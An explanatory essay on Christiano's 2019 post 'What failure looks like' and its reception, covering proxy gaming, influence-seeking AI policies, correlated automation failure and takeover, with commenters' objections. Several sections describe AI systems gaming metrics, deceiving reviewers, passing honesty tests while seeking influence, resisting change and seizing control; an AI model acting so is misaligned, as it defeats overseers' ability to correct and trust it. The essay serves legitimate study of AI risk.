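# Early Stories of Gradual AI Catastrophe and Whether Their Recognition Was Delayed

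## What are gradual-failure stories, and what would delayed recognition of them mean?

A gradual-failure story is an account of AI catastrophe in which people lose control over years, through many ordinary-looking steps, with no single decisive attack. The best-known early example is *What failure looks like* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named a closely related danger, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and people gradually lose influence even if no AI plans to take power. That paper started a line of research, and with it came the view that Christiano had been right early and that the field had been slow to notice.

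The mild form of this view is easy to find. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Christiano with describing the scenario and Kulveit's group with "further grounding for this prediction". The stronger form adds that an idea from 2019 was properly recognized only after 2025. That claim needs separate evidence, because a later paper can support an earlier prediction that nobody had neglected. Established LessWrong users ranked Christiano's post first in the *2019 Review*, the site's vote on the best posts of that year, which counts against the claim that recognition was delayed.

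### Takeover and gradual failure

The story that dominated earlier discussion centres on a single AI system. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, took a version of this as his "default scenario" and concluded that the first such system would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a system could be dangerous without any malice. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would do better if it acquired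 resources and stopped its overseers from interfering, and the same is true of almost any other goal. In these takeover stories, AI seizes control from people, usually quickly and deliberately.

Suppose a housing association buys software to handle tenants' repair requests and judges it by how many requests it closes each week. At first, repairs get faster. But the software keeps whatever raises its score, and over time it starts persuading tenants that damp is normal and making the request form so long that few people finish it. The weekly figures stay excellent. The managers rely on reports written by the same software, the clerks who used to run the repairs desk have retired, and hiring new ones would cost more than the neighbouring associations pay. The board loses control of repairs gradually, without any attack. A gradual-failure story describes roughly this process, repeated across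 firms, police forces and ministries until the people nominally in charge can no longer change course.

The obvious objection to a gradual-failure story is that people would notice the problem and fix it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that systems that do not seek power can do only as much harm as the power they already hold allows, and will not fight to keep that power when people try to stop them. It is therefore hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. A gradual-failure story is convincing only if it can answer this objection. Christiano's answer is that fixing the problem becomes too complex for human reasoning and is left to the same kind of automated trial and error that caused it. The housing board faces a similar difficulty on a small scale, since everything it knows about repairs comes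 through the software.

Some texts do not fit neatly under just one label. Part I of Christiano's post, about the pursuit of what can be measured, is entirely a gradual-failure story. Part II, about AI systems that seek influence, starts gradually but can end in a sudden collapse, so it is closer to a takeover story.

Three terms recur throughout this literature. One is *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. Here, the number of closed requests is a proxy for dry, working homes. A proxy may track its target well enough while nobody optimises hard for it, but strong optimisation raises the number in ways that don't improve the homes.

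An AI system has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its operators want. Burden and colleagues define alignment more broadly, as behaviour that accords with the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. The repairs software lacks intent alignment, because the association wanted repairs and the software pursues closed requests. Christiano offers his two stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. On their view, software that did what the association wanted would still have replaced the clerks, and the tenants would still have lost any influence that came from the association's need for people to do the work. How far the 2025 paper repeats the 2019 post depends a good deal on this difference.

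*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that even a slow takeoff can take only a handful of years, and "gradual" can mean the same. Christiano's stories need enough time for AI to spread widely through society. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotypical AI takeover, with much the same problems playing out inside one laboratory. But a takeover is also possible in a slow takeoff. Carlsmith's argument relies less than earlier ones on very rapid progress or on one actor dominating the world, and he still put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and above 10 per cent a year later.

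### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum register approval

Much of the evidence about the 2019 post's reception comes from two linked websites, and their numbers are easy to misread. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the weighted total is the post's or comment's karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", so it doesn't necessarily mean the voter thinks the post is true. Karma also doesn't show how many people voted, because some votes count for more than others. In the table of vote weights by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, and sixteen from someone with 500,000.

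The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 as a smaller site for researchers. By its own account in 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post there without review and could promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. According to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate reputation scores. Christiano's post therefore has two scores, which in September 2025 were 437 on LessWrong and 106 on the Forum. The Forum score is the better guide to what specialists thought. The LessWrong score includes their votes too, since a member's vote on a shared post changes both scores.

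LessWrong's moderators curated Christiano's post. Each week they pick about three posts that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important", mark them with a star and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 addresses, and typically over half of the recipients opened the email. Curation reflects the judgement of a handful of people, and because it also draws attention to a post, it is awkward to use as independent evidence that readers liked it.

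The Annual Review exists to correct for early enthusiasm. Each winter, LessWrong users go back to posts that are one to two years old and ask whether they still look valuable, a process that LessWrong's page on the Review compares to peer review. The rules have changed over the years. Currently, to reach the final vote, a post needs two positive votes in a preliminary round of about two weeks, then at least one written review during a month of discussion. Voting is quadratic. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a vote of strength 4 uses 10 points and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of strength 9, and LessWrong scales down the votes of anyone who exceeds that total.

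RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports that of 4,826 posts written in 2024, 671 were nominated, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and only 50 earned a place in the site's "Best of" display. There were 363 voters. The Review has a serious limitation as a measure of delayed recognition because each year's posts go through it only once. It can show that users valued a 2019 post by early 2021, but it cannot show that a post's standing rose in its sixth year.

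### Attention, endorsement and use

"Recognition" can mean attention, endorsement or use, and the claim of delay may be true of one and false of another. A post gets *attention* when people read it and link to it, *endorsement* when they judge it right or important, and *use* when someone builds research on it, for instance by running an experiment based on it or by finding a way to measure one of its ideas.

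The websites' numbers cover these very unevenly. Inbound links, the links to a post from later posts and comments, measure attention, and a critic's link counts as much as an admirer's. Karma mixes attention with endorsement. The Review comes closest to measuring endorsement itself. RobertM's launch post for the Review of December 2025 includes the heading *Are we full of bullshit?*, and a commenter there suggested comparing the most upvoted posts with the Review's results to find those that were "popular but not endorsed". The launch post's instructions also slightly encourage reviewers to describe use. A reviewer who writes that a post changed their plans, and how, helps voters more than one who writes that they often link to it. But none of these figures measures use, and finding out how a paper was used requires opening the later papers and checking what they took from it.

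An invented case shows how widely the three can diverge. In 2019 someone posts an essay arguing that ports which automate their cranes will lose the ability to unload a ship by hand within a decade. Hundreds of people upvote it, the moderators curate it, it wins its year's Review, and introductory courses assign it. Most people who work on port safety have read it and agree with it. Yet for six years nobody counts the ports that still keep a manual crew or works out how long a crew stays competent without practice, and no funder pays for either. Then in 2025 a research group defines a "manual recovery time" and measures it at forty ports, and a dozen papers follow.

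The essay received attention within weeks and endorsement within two years, but it was put to use six years late. Even that delay doesn't quite amount to neglect, because there may have been too few automated ports to measure in 2019. Alternatively, the group may have started from accident records and added the essay to its references at the end. In that case, the essay has still had very little use, however many citations it gets.

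Recognition can also differ by audience. Only 88 people voted on the posts of 2019, all of them users of one website. Christiano's post topped that list, but economists, machine-learning academics and government officials could still have ignored it completely. The same difficulty affects any comparison with "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that draw few citations for many years and then a sudden burst, because forums and academic journals could have started citing the post heavily at different times.

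### Main texts, 2019 to 2026

Most of the exact dates below come from the list of inbound links under *What failure looks like*, which has entries for every year from 2019 to 2026.

- 17 March 2019: Christiano posts *What failure looks like*.
- 23 August 2019: *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, on takeover without a fast takeoff.
- 27 December 2019: *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an early criticism.
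- 29 July 2020: Ben Pace's *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, a summary of the post and its comments.
- 20 September 2020: *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*.
- 1 February 2021: LessWrong publishes the results of its Review of 2019 posts.
- March 2021: Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, on failure through many interacting systems.
- April 2021: Carlsmith makes his report on power-seeking AI public.
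- 8 June 2021: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.
- 1 November 2022: *Clarifying AI X-risk*, alongside a *Threat Model Literature Review*.
- 2023: Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI.
- 2024: Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper on "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risk from AI.
- 2 February 2024: *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk*, a criticism whose full title also denies that alignment would solve the problem.
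- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment*.
- 2 February 2025: *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*.
- 15 August 2025: *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.
- 10 March 2026: *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*.

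## What did the 2019 post "What failure looks like" claim?

Christiano offered *What failure looks like* as a more realistic picture of catastrophe than the usual story of a sudden takeover. Part I ends with society losing control over whatever it can't measure, which he called "going out with a whimper". In Part II, many influence-seeking systems fail at the same time, which he called "going out with a bang". The post takes ten minutes to read and contains no experiments or numerical estimates. Several of its claims became clear only in the comments, where Christiano also admitted that parts of the post were misleading.

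### Part I: getting what you measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different appeals and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would influence him. Either way, it soon finds out whether it has succeeded. A friend might instead want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. No early result shows whether the friend's advice was good, so trial and error is little use and the friend has to understand the question.

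Christiano argues that trial and error works better for goals that can be measured over a short period, such as reducing reported crime, than for goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal. He writes that people currently have real power over where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. In his scenario, they lose that power even if their thinking is as good as ever, because other ways of getting results improve much faster.

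He then gives examples from several institutions. Companies serve their customers as measured by profit, until the most profitable strategies are manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing people who complain. Legislation seems to address real problems, eventually by weakening the public's ability to perceive problems. Even rich investors lose out, because when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

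A small invented example shows when a proxy separates from the thing it stands for. A police agency has 10 units of effort to spend in a district with 100 crimes a year, all of them reported. A unit spent on prevention cuts both real and reported crime by 1. A unit spent on discouraging reports leaves real crime alone and cuts reported crime by *k*. If the agency spends *d* units on discouragement and the rest on prevention, reported crime falls by

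(10 − *d*) + *kd* = 10 + (*k* − 1)*d*.

An agency that cares only about reported crime will choose whatever value of *d* makes this number largest.

| | Units on prevention | Units on discouraging reports | Reported crimes | Real crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| *k* = 3 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

In both rows, the managers care only about the reported figure. At *k* = 0.5 the agency does its job properly, while at *k* = 3 it publishes much better figures and prevents no crime. The only difference between the rows is how well discouragement works. The switch at *k* = 1 is total only because the example assumes that every unit of effort does as much as the last. With diminishing returns, effort would shift gradually to discouragement as *k* rose, and the change would be harder to spot.

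In these terms, Christiano expects a wide enough search to raise *k*. But machine learning could improve prevention too, and if a unit of prevention cut crime by 4, the agency would return to prevention even at *k* = 3. Part I's argument therefore holds only if manipulation improves faster than the real work, which the post doesn't establish. An earlier piece by Christiano, which the researcher Carl Shulman quoted in the comments, offers a reason to expect this, which is that what reaches a sensor is much less constrained than the world itself, so faking a good result tends to be much easier than producing one.

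Christiano expects that people would fight back for a while by spotting the abuses, improving the proxies and adding rules against manipulation. Suppose an inspector takes 2.5 points off the agency's score for every unit of discouragement. At *k* = 3, each unit is then worth only 0.5, and prevention scores higher again. But the agency keeps searching, and it may find a way of discouraging reports that inspectors recognise only one time in five. The average penalty drops to 0.5, a unit of discouragement is worth 2.5, and the agency abandons prevention a second time. Each round leaves the inspectors with a trick that is harder to understand. Once the tricks are too hard for people, automated systems take over inspection, and they need a measurable goal of their own, such as the number of abuses found.

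Donald Hobson, another commenter, used almost the same example to argue against the post. Hobson wrote that a system told to reduce crime might make the crime report forms longer, but people would quickly realise what it was doing. They would have to catch it and patch it many times before it found a method nobody noticed, and mistrust after major failures would slow deployment. Unless a superintelligence arrived first, Hobson didn't expect the result to be much more powerful or worse aligned than modern capitalism.

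Christiano gave a fuller answer to this kind of objection in December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He compared AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. If one of them fools a weekly review, the employer finds out later and starts judging the work over a month as well. Each such fix works, so the problems that remain are always longer-term or more elaborate than any people have seen. In the worst case, the systems fool people irreversibly, either because people never find out or because the systems take control of the review. On this account, Hobson's patches would succeed every time and give people false confidence. Christiano didn't claim to know that such irreversible deceptions would be possible, and called this "a complicated empirical question".

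Part I has no dramatic ending, and Christiano concludes that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people sense a problem, and there may be populist movements for reform, but these are mostly misdirected. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer for a while and because what the machines do looks much like corporate lobbying or official corruption. The machines' goals also include the appearance of prosperity, so good economic news is less reassuring than it seems. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the same loss of understanding inside factories, where people can no longer judge a design because they don't know what the robots are doing or why.

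### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part II, Christiano argues that machine learning could produce AI systems that tend to increase their own influence, as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. They can all come to dominate the larger system around them unless competitors or deliberate suppression hold them back.

Training tries out enormous numbers of *policies* (learned rules for deciding what to do) and refines the ones that score well on some objective. Suppose one of these policies understands its situation and aims to gain influence in the long run. It does what its developers want, because they will change or discard it if it does badly and use it if it does well. It therefore scores as well as a policy that sincerely pursues the intended goal, and training selects only on the score.

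Erich Grunewald, commenting in 2023, found this slightly confusing and wondered whether it was circular. He asked why training should favour influence-seekers when the objective rewards good performance and not gaining influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run, though nobody gave it that goal. It could reason that getting a low loss (a small error in training) would lead to more paperclips later, and training would then select it for its low loss. In an earlier reply, to John Maxwell, Christiano had said he worried more that the selection process would itself turn up policies that seek influence than that people would specify a goal that influence happens to serve.

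He didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. A wide variety of goals would make influence useful, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target, so a search might well find influence-seekers more often than systems with the intended goal. On the other hand, training gradually modifies policies that already do well, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour while the system was still too crude to gain anything by scheming. But if the system became sophisticated before it grasped the goal perfectly, a little more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

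Testing for good behaviour may not help, and careless testing can make things worse. Suppose a government gives more responsibility to AI systems that seem honest and cooperative. An honest system passes, but so does an influence-seeker that has worked out what the government is looking for. The influence-seeker may do better, since it is optimising for the test while the honest system is doing its work. Christiano calls such safeguards "immune systems" and thinks they work only while whoever runs them understands more than the influence-seekers do. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the safeguards have to be automated too, and training them could produce more influence-seekers.

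Jan Kulveit, later first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforwardly doing the task. Training that penalised computation could then partly suppress it. Kulveit saw this as some grounds for optimism, but added that it might not hold for much more capable systems.

At first, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice because doing so gains them influence. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, for instance when an automated company runs off with the money. People generally understand the danger but can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them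 into acting.

The disaster is a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. An influence-seeking system has more to gain by behaving well as long as people could recover from such a failure, but once society depends on its machines too heavily to recover, the system gains more by securing a strong position for the aftermath. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. In his view, this differs from an ordinary accident because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of.

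He also describes a quieter version, in which governments and armies automate bit by bit until one day a military commander gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic, but their attempts to respond depend on the same machines.

### Shulman's objection and the use of force

A reader of the post could easily miss that the machines end up with the military power. Dylan Matthews wrote for the news site Vox that Part I "envisions human irrelevance" and not exactly extinction. He took Part II to be about programs that become extremely good at influencing people, the way a start-up founder has to influence investors.

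In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Shulman argued that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers on this point. If AI systems with bad goals end up running or building the armed forces, people can't take power back from them even if everyone unites. Shulman thought it important to explain both how the world gets onto this path and where it leads, and suspected that Christiano's interest in the first had kept him from explaining the second clearly.

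Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that Matthews had misread Part II and that the word "influence" had probably misled people, since he had meant control of the military to be a central example. He also agreed that he and his readers had miscommunicated about the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he stood by the image of the ignored order and didn't want to make robot armies central to the story, because he expected failure to come soon after it became possible, and by easier means than winning a war. He admitted that stressing those easier means could also mislead readers, by making unity and stability look like a solution when they would only delay failure. But he saw a similar problem with stressing the armies, because people would be in trouble whether or not a literal robot army existed.

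Christiano said Part I was different because robot armies weren't a short-term concern there. He thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people, for instance by training them to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the facts that revealed the deeper problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman replied with Christiano's earlier warning that an AI judged by its sensors might tamper with them.

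In his reply, Christiano explained why Part I is so mild. He thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected a near miss, in which they had solved enough of the problem to prevent killing and sensor-tampering for a long time. A more pessimistic person would naturally imagine a more complete failure. Shulman doubted that a near miss could last, because people would either use their fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, or lose the ability to undo it and go on to lose nearly everything. Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so using them this way works best if people can check their answers.

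Christiano conceded even more about timing. He wrote that Part I was misleading because it describes the last period in which people could have prevented disaster, and that period could look very brief from outside. If there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He considered the last sentence of Part I, about spreading through the stars, the most misleading. A robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still do something then, and because his description of it didn't rely on his views about how explosively AI would develop afterwards.

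By 2021 Christiano had tied the two parts more closely together. In a later remark, posted by a commenter called Mau, he called catastrophic versions of Part I a "subset/framing/whatever" of misaligned power-seeking, and said that power-seeking was the main way the problem gets locked in. The reasoning seems to be that if software optimises for the wrong crime figure but people can still switch it off, they can repair the damage once they notice it. The damage becomes permanent if the software, or something else, prevents the repair. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* is consistent with this reading, since it summarises the post as describing "agentic" AI systems across society that developers have trained on proxies such as positive feedback from an operator.

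Dependence on AI could also prevent a repair, even if the AI is obedient rather than power-seeking. When Filan asked why people couldn't take the work back, Christiano first said that they might have nothing comparably efficient to use instead, and that opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. He then added that AI systems greatly outnumbering people could stop them from reversing course. Kulveit and colleagues later put much more weight on dependence.

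In the same interview, Christiano still expected gradual change by default. He described somebody who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing seems to happen, and they can't find out why or whom to blame. He thought the drift would stay peaceful because people probably wouldn't push back very hard. If they did, it could turn violent, and by default he expected AI systems to be running most of the militaries that mattered. He also guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making people obsolete in only one to five years. It is therefore a mistake to credit the 2019 post with predicting a long, peaceful loss of influence to AI systems that never seek power. Part I can give that impression when read alone, but Christiano had corrected much of it himself.

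### An old problem with new tools

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why powerful AI should make any of this worse. Baumann argued that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that companies already seek influence, which societies usually manage to limit. Baumann also suspected that difficulty with hard-to-measure goals was a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system could overcome. Zvi thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything that lacked a short-term measurement, and asked whether Christiano was predicting the future or describing the present.

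Christiano replied to Baumann that, to a large extent, "ML" means a few technologies that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many options and choose the one with the best predicted result. Both need a measure of success. He agreed that this isn't a necessary feature of AI and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. This concession makes Part I conditional on how people build AI, though he added that, in a sense, getting past the limitation "requires 'solving alignment'".

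Christiano clarified the claim in a reply to Richard Ngo, in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021). Ngo had understood the argument to be mainly about competition in business and politics. Christiano said he wasn't assuming that competition would get stronger. Organisations with easily measured goals already tend to outcompete the rest, and he expected AI to increase their advantage. In the crime example, *k* can rise from 0.5 to 3 without the agency's superiors becoming more demanding.

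Kulveit and Maxwell also questioned whether proxies must diverge from what people want. Kulveit suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world. If so, good enough proxies could capture them, though Kulveit wasn't sure they would continue to do so as AI improved. Maxwell asked why developers couldn't test many measurements and keep those that generalised best. This might well help, but somebody still has to decide what counts as generalising well, and in the hard cases nobody can measure that. Later in 2019, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raised three further objections to Part I.

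Rohin Shah made what I would call the most hopeful objection in the thread, were it not for the condition it depends on.

Shah commented that Part I assumes human reasoning stays about as powerful as it is now, but that people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their reasoning. Shah therefore somewhat expected even Part I to be solved by default. Nobody replied to the comment, but the post contains part of a reply. Its first example contrasts persuading someone, which is easy to measure, with helping them figure out what's true, which is hard to measure. If developers train an assistant on whether its users feel convinced, it may learn to persuade them, and they will feel that their reasoning has improved. Shah's remedy works if people can train AI to help them reason well before they depend on it for their judgements. Christiano was working on this approach himself, so he and Shah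 disagreed more about how likely it was to arrive without special effort than about the remedy itself.

### Why would the systems fail together?

Ngo argued against Part II that the influence-seeking systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and try to prevent it. Ngo compared them to world leaders. Humanity might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

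Wei Dai, another commenter, thought such a failure could happen without much coordination, as in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. Wei Dai suggested that leaders of rich democracies don't do this today because a coup wouldn't get them anything better than the power they already have. But AI systems might expect people to take back their lost influence, or might see a chance to seize human resources during the chaos.

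Ngo replied that everything depends on whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while other systems opposed them. That seemed difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually become as powerful as countries if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo thought they probably would, but was very unsure, because it depended on details such as the balance between attack and defence and the proportion of powerful systems that were mostly aligned. Wei Dai added that the systems might stay peaceful because they expected to end up with most of the universe anyway, which would be almost as bad. By the end, Ngo was mainly questioning whether things would go badly in this way.

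In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained in more detail how systems might fail together. If one AI system misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert people, so a system that rebels alone would lose. Rebellion becomes reasonable only if the other systems will join in. This leaves two stable situations, much as in a human revolt. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or nothing deters any of them because each expects the rest to rebel too. A war could move the world from the first situation to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few early defections could do the same if they made human defeat look more likely and drew in more systems. The less effort a joint takeover would need, the fewer defections it would take.

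This answers Ngo's point about coordination, since the systems need only similar expectations, not a binding agreement. But it relies on the most capable systems sharing the same flaw, which Christiano treated as a condition of the scenario. He described his conclusions as somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent.

Ngo reread the 2019 post for examples of influence-seeking behaviour, found it "all very vague", and lowered his confidence in the scenario as a result. The post doesn't explain what the failing systems in the cascade are doing, or whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before people lost the ability to recover. His complaint is fair, because the cascade combines two kinds of failure. Some systems fail because conditions have become unfamiliar, and others change their behaviour because they now stand to gain from disaster. People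 might recover from the accidental failures, which need no coordination. Deliberate failures are much harder to recover from, but they need the later argument about shared expectations to explain how the systems would coordinate.

### What the post left out, and what was already old

Wei Dai's first comment, the most upvoted in the thread, argued that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single story was likely to cover most of the risk, and that a vivid one might stick in readers' minds as the only thing to worry about. Wei Dai's alternatives included AI-driven propaganda that could leave everyone effectively insane, and AI-run companies that could merge until one system controlled a whole country's economy. Christiano replied that the mergers would make his scenarios worse without changing their outline, and that the propaganda was a separate problem from intent alignment. Wei Dai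 would have classified them the other way round, since mass manipulation looks like an extreme case of getting what you measure. The disagreement shows that the boundaries of Part I were unclear from the start, which makes it easy to find later events or papers that seem to confirm it.

Near the top of *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote, "None of the concerns in this post are novel." He described Part II as an instance of "optimization daemons", an existing term for unintended goal-seeking processes that arise inside a search for something else. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that Part II also closely matches Bostrom's older story, in which an AI prepares covertly, behaves well until it is strong enough, and then takes over. Part I also has a precedent in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

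Christiano wanted to add an account of failure in a "business as usual" world, without a sudden leap in AI, a war or people failing to pay attention. He told Wei Dai that it was important to understand this case. Readers could then separate their doubts about those aggravating factors from their doubts about whether there was any risk at all.

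## How was the 2019 post received in its first five years?

Christiano's *What failure looks like* quickly drew attention. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, linked to it eleven days after it appeared, and Vox covered it for a general audience. In late 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's explanation of its August grants and an annual comparison of alignment charities, both of which donors would have read, also linked to it. The LessWrong moderator who curated the post thought it made an important argument, and expected the post and its comments "to function as a reference-work for quite a while". In July 2020, Ben Pace condensed the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs, partly to see whether LessWrong could make a habit of condensing long discussions.

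### An early critique of Part I

The first long criticism, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, came in December 2019. In it, a user called Grue_Slinky said they didn't see why Part I was likely enough to worry about, and gave three reasons for doubt, without claiming that any was decisive.

Grue_Slinky thought people usually try a new method on everything, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop. One historical example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he stopped using the algorithm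 to plan his meals.

Dantzig could check the menu his algorithm recommended before anyone cooked it. One reply made roughly this point, saying that people were free to ignore the recommendations of early algorithms, whereas the systems in Part I act on the world with some autonomy and their mistakes are harder to see. Another commenter thought history offered no real precedent, because Part I applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent.

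Grue_Slinky also asked why nobody could see the problem yet if it builds up gradually. Commenters suggested as examples biased classifiers, since nobody can measure fairness directly, and social media algorithms that may make people's views more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. The second example is closer to Christiano's story, but it depended on a disputed claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

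The last objection was that machine learning has many weaknesses, so it is odd to base a catastrophe on just one. For example, a country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from, so deep learning is little use for predicting it. One could equally worry that AI will advance microeconomics and leave macroeconomics behind. The best answer in the comments was that deep learning would probably overcome its other weaknesses in time. The commenter expected it to overcome the one in Christiano's story too, but thought that one was the most likely to persist. Neither the commenter nor Christiano had much evidence that it was the hardest problem.

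The same commenter pictured Part I as a world in which everyone alive has a great life but humanity has lost more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value. The commenter had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found Part I convincing as a world worse to live in than the present one. So readers could agree that Part I was a serious risk while imagining quite different outcomes.

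### How Part I could become permanent

Sam Clarke spent about 70 hours on Part I, mostly during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and discussed it with about ten people. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Clarke called the post "an excellent and much-needed addition" to the understanding of AI risk, but found Part I "more confusing and nebulous than part 2". Clarke argued that unless the scenario in Part I kills everyone, it is an existential catastrophe only if people get stuck in it, and that Christiano hadn't made clear why they would.

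Clarke proposed five mechanisms, three of which delay a fix. Companies and governments that refuse to use AI lose out to those that use it, people who profit from the systems lobby against regulation, and it is unclear whether anything is wrong because every figure people can check is improving. The other two could make the situation permanent. People may come to depend on AI as they now depend on electricity, and lose the skills to replace it once medical and law schools have closed. The AI systems may also resist being changed, because a change would lower their scores.

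History gives some support to each mechanism, though they mostly appear together. In Clarke's account of New Zealand, Māori tribes traded land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war.

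Rohin Shah liked this comparison and thought it close to how he expected such a failure to happen. Of the five mechanisms, he put most weight on dependence and resistance. But the comparison is imperfect support for Part I, because the British were an organised group with their own aims and an army, which fits a story about influence-seeking at least as well. Clarke's other main example, the adoption of farming, is better evidence that people can become trapped without an opponent planning it. Farming may have made life worse on average for thousands of years, but farmers couldn't go back to hunting and gathering because there were too many of them and they had lost the skills. However, farming societies also displaced their neighbours by force.

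Another critic later argued that none of the five mechanisms could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI sought power. The critic noted that YouTube had at first maximised clicks but had since changed its recommendation system to learn from human feedback, so correcting a bad proxy didn't seem especially hard. The objection is strong against competition and lobbying, which usually slow reform without ruling it out, but weaker against dependence, because people may be unable to switch off a system they need even if it doesn't resist.

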